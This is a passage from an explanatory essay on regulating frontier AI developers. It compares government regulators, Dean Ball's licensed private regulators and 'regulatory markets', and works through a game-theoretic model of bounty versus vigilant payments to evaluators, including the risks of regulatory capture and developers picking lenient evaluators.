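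A regulator's source of funding also matters. Wallach reports Carpenter's concern that the Food and Drug Administration's reliance on fees from drug companies has helped the industry shape the debate and led to hurried reviews. New York will charge large developers for the cost of running its AI office. The risk of capture is lower if the law fixes the charge than if the office has to bargain with the companies over its budget.

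Ball doubts that governments will pay enough. He points to the federal bureau that enforces chip export controls, which has lacked money and modern computer systems despite support from both parties. He expects philanthropists to fund private evaluators more generously. Their money would make evaluators less dependent on developers but could make them dependent on donors, some of whom also invest in AI companies.

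### Ball's plan and regulatory markets

Ball also worries about capture by people outside the AI industry. Lawyers, doctors and teachers could press a central regulator to restrict AI products that compete with them, for example by requiring a licensed professional to check the output. He therefore wants several private bodies to regulate, under a government commission that could license and investigate them but not write broad rules of its own.

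Each body would publish its own safety standards and audit its developers once a year. To keep the bodies independent, lawmakers could make staff sell their shares in AI companies, bar recent industry employees from the boards and limit how many other staff come from the industry.

Ball drew on a proposal by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and legal scholar Gillian Hadfield for "regulatory markets", in which licensed private regulators compete for developers' business.

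| | Ball's plan | Regulatory market |
|---|---|---|
| Must developers take part? | No | Yes |
| Who sets the goals? | Each private body sets standards | The government sets targets |
| What do developers gain? | Protection from lawsuits over users' misuse | Permission to operate |
| Who chooses the evaluator? | The developer | The developer |

Voluntary participation is a serious weakness if the aim is to stop free-riding. A follower with few assets has little use for protection from lawsuits, so it could stay out and keep skipping safeguards. A regulatory market would require it to participate.

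Both designs let developers choose their evaluator, so they may pick the most lenient one. Ball answers that the commission could revoke a negligent body's licence, and all its clients would then lose their legal protection. Suppose that protection is worth $50 million a year to a developer, and choosing a lenient body saves it $5 million a year. The threat deters the developer only if it thinks the annual chance of losing a year's protection is above 10%. The commission might also hesitate to punish a body that had certified most of the industry, because careful developers would lose protection along with careless ones.

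### How to pay evaluators

*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models how a government could reward private evaluators in a regulatory market. Each evaluator chooses to be thorough or lax, and developers see this choice before deciding whether to develop AI safely. Over time, evaluators and developers copy whichever behaviour earns more.

A "bounty" pays evaluators only when they catch an unsafe developer. A "vigilant" payment goes to every evaluator, but the government takes it back from those who miss unsafe behaviour. In the main example, the reward is 1.2. A thorough evaluator spends 1 and catches 60% of unsafe developers, while a lax evaluator spends nothing and catches none. The table shows what evaluators earn.

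| Developers' behaviour | Bounty, thorough | Bounty, lax | Vigilant, thorough | Vigilant, lax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only if the evaluator is thorough | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

With a bounty, thorough evaluators lose money whatever developers do. A larger bounty would not solve the problem, because thorough evaluators scare developers into behaving safely and then have nobody to catch. Evaluators then give up, and developers become unsafe again.

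The vigilant payment makes thoroughness worthwhile in the last row, where thorough evaluators earn 0.2 instead of 0. But once developers are always safe, lax evaluators earn 1.2 and thorough ones only 0.2, so some evaluators grow complacent. Bova and colleagues found that many, but not all, evaluators stayed thorough where safety mattered most. The FRONTIER Act's licensing rules for verification organisations would create a similar incentive.

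Bova and colleagues also compared the market with a government regulator that was equally good at catching unsafe developers. The government did better at preventing dangerous behaviour, because it never became lax. It did worse when the risks were low, because it kept slowing down developers that society would have been better off leaving alone. When the model included large harms to outsiders, overregulation mattered much less. The model's case for a market over a government regulator is therefore weakest for the frontier laws, which mainly address such harms.

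Vigilant payments also depend on the government discovering what an evaluator missed. Officials may be able to do this for a failed classifier, which they can test themselves. It is much harder when an evaluator misses a 0.1% chance of catastrophe, because there will usually be no sign of the mistake. A regulatory market therefore needs publicly funded experts too.

Bova and colleagues' model does not include capture. They argue that a company would struggle to collude with most evaluators in a large market. But a developer that can choose its evaluator needs to win over only one. The model avoids this problem by matching developers with evaluators, and a government could do the same. Evaluators would then compete for the government's licence, and a reputation for leniency would no longer bring them clients.
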